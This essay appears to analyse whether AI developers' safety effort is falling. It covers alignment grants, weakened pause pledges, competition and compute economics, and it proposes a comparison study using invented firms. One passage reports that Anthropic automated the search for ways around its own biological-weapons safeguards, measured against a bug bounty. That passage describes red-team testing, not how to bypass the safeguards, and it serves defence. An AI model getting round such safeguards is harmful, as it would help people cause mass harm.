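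Grants specifically for alignment are much smaller. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. That is 0.015% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power this year. Google DeepMind runs a fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, and its priorities include oversight and interpretability. Anthropic pays fellows to spend four months on safety research with guidance from its staff, and gives outside researchers credits to use its models, usually $1,000 each.

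Comparing these grants with a company's whole computing bill makes the company's safety effort look smaller than it is, since most safety spending presumably happens inside the company. Outside grants still matter for delivery risk, because academics and independent researchers do not lose their jobs when a developer changes its strategy, and the developer cannot easily reassign them to its next product. But a $1,000 credit will not pay for the kind of search that Anthropic ran with dozens of agents, so outside researchers may find it hard to check automated alignment research at the scale companies produce it.

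### What else could explain the changes

These figures show one broken pledge, one closed team and a change of direction in another company's interpretability work, but not a general decline in safety effort. The companies have also weakened promises to stop if their models become too dangerous. Each of these changes could have several causes.

The clearest written evidence concerns the effect of competition. In 2025, OpenAI added to its safety framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind committed in the first version of its framework to pause development or deployment in certain circumstances, said in the second only that its response might include a pause, and dropped the commitment in the third. The Institute found that Anthropic and Meta had weakened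 similar pledges. These pledges concern when a company would stop, and a company could weaken them without cutting its safety staff. But if competition can lead executives to reconsider public pledges, it can probably also affect their unpublished safety budgets.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, also blamed competition when he resigned in September 2026. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He adds that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document, so the filing may understate what the company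 would give up.

Customer demand would reduce safety work even without rivals. Anthropic earned about $2.07 for each dollar it spent on computing power in the second quarter. At that average rate, moving another 1% of its computing power from paying customers to safety would cost $116 million in revenue a quarter. The reassigned processors may earn more or less than the average, and taking them from capability research instead would not reduce immediate sales. Still, the calculation shows why a safety team may struggle to get processors at a company with plenty of cash. It also fits the accounts of what happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024.

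The departures from OpenAI are harder to interpret because they could be a cause or a result of reduced safety effort. Sutskever's absence made it harder for his team to get processors, but Leike had already been struggling to get them when he left. If a developer loses ten safety researchers and takes a year to replace them, safety effort falls even if the budget stays the same.

A changed view of research is the most convincing explanation for Google DeepMind's shift in interpretability, because the team gave detailed reasons based on results in its own field. Automation could still have played a part, since the opportunities the team cited came from rapid AI progress, but using better models for current research is different from leaving the research to them.

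Anthropic's testing of its safeguards is an example of AI labour replacing human labour. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. It expected the work to involve a lot of automation and gave itself until January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September for its biological weapons safeguards.

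If Anthropic now paid fewer people to look for these weaknesses, it would spend less on human safety work, but its safeguards might get as much testing as before. Safety work would shift from people to AI without being postponed, because the AI is already doing it. People might still find weaknesses that the automated system misses, which is a reason to keep some of the bounty going.

There is very little evidence that expecting AI to solve alignment has actually led anyone to postpone safety work. The closest is one critic's impression that alignment researchers outside the big companies had given up on theoretical work because they expected AI to do it. Developers can clearly neglect safety without holding that expectation, since those that publish the least safety research are not the ones known for plans to automate it. The Institute's list contains no safety papers from xAI, DeepSeek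 or Mistral, and the Institute found no strategy for existential safety at any of the three.

Competition and customer demand are therefore the best-supported explanations for OpenAI's failure to supply its team, though how much each contributed is unknown. The expectation that AI will automate alignment work could also be having a smaller effect, which would be visible only in internal documents.

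### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could look for signs that expecting AI help later weakens safety effort by comparing safety teams before and after a developer changes its forecast of when AI will be able to do the teams' work. Competition should affect all safety teams, whereas an expectation of later help should mainly affect teams whose work AI is likely to take over soon, such as labelling a model's features. It should have less effect on teams whose work is hard to automate, such as designing tests for new kinds of deception.

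The study would need four kinds of information for each team and each quarter:

- the number of staff, the money and the computing power it asked for and received
- the hours that AI agents worked for it
- its output, such as the number of transcripts it checked or tests it validated
- the date by which its budget-holders expected AI to do most of its work

Outside experts would rate how easy each team's work was to automate. They should do this before seeing any budgets, so that they can't label a team "easy to automate" because it shrank.

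Some of this information already exists. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter in 2023 and 2024, so it should have records of what safety teams asked for and what managers refused. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI evaluator METR, describes how Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. If Anthropic also asked the people who set safety budgets similar questions about automation every quarter, it could compare changes in their expectations with its safety spending.

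Suppose that Northgate and an invented rival, Eastmoor, each have 20 people labelling features and 20 designing tests. A surprising experiment then convinces Northgate's directors that AI will do most interpretability work a year earlier than they had thought. Eastmoor's directors doubt the result and keep their forecast. Six months later, the teams look like this:

| | Labelling features | Designing tests | Extra fall in labelling |
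|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, which changed its forecast | 20 → 12 | 20 → 18 | 6 |
| Eastmoor, which did not | 20 → 17 | 20 → 18 | 1 |

Both companies lost two test designers, perhaps because a third company had overtaken them. Eastmoor lost one more labeller than test designers, perhaps because AI tools had already made the labelling team more productive. Subtracting Eastmoor's extra fall from Northgate's leaves five posts. This is the estimate of what the changed forecast did:

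(8 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 5

The calculation is valid only if the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers could test this by checking whether the companies' teams had changed in similar ways in earlier quarters. They would also need to look at the test designers separately, because a forecast of earlier automation might lead Northgate to hire more of them if it needed better tests sooner. The subtraction would then count that increase as a further cut in labelling.

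Measuring output would help to show whether AI has replaced safety staff or the work has been postponed. If Northgate's agents label as many features as the eight people used to, AI has replaced them, but if the features go unlabeled, Northgate has postponed the work. Postponement could still be justified if nothing Northgate releases in the meantime depends on the labels. Cuts to work that AI is unlikely to do soon would be more worrying. If Northgate had cut its test designers to 12 after the new forecast while Eastmoor kept 18, most of the difference would probably be excess crowding out.

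Each of the rival explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Work most likely to shrink | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most kinds, after a rival gains ground | Similar cuts at companies that doubt automation |
| Customer demand | Work that needs many processors | Managers refuse computing power but approve new staff |
| Departures | Teams that people have left | Vacant posts with money still available |
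| Changed research views | One method, whether or not AI can do it | Internal criticism of that method's results |
| AI already doing the work | Routine work by people | Agents work more hours and output holds up |
| Expectation of later help | Work that budget-holders think AI will soon do | Output falls before AI is able to replace it |

OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built a research intern would be a poor test of whether expected help from AI reduces present safety effort, because other companies learned from it both that automation was advancing and that a rival was doing well. A result specific to alignment research would be better, and a disappointing result would be the most informative. In April, for instance, a method that Claude agents had discovered failed to produce a clear improvement when Anthropic tried it in its production training system. If expected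 help holds down present effort, results like that should lead developers to restore some human posts, which competition gives them no reason to do.

Even a well-designed study could compare only a few companies, with perhaps ten or so safety teams at each. It could detect a team being cut by half but would probably miss a cut of 5%. Researchers would still need internal documents that give the reasons for particular decisions.

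The main obstacle to studying whether expecting AI to solve alignment later weakens safety effort today is getting access to developers' internal data. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will check figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing power, and could collect most of the data a study would need. But a study would also need a developer to compare Anthropic with, so at least one other leading developer would have to open its budgets too.
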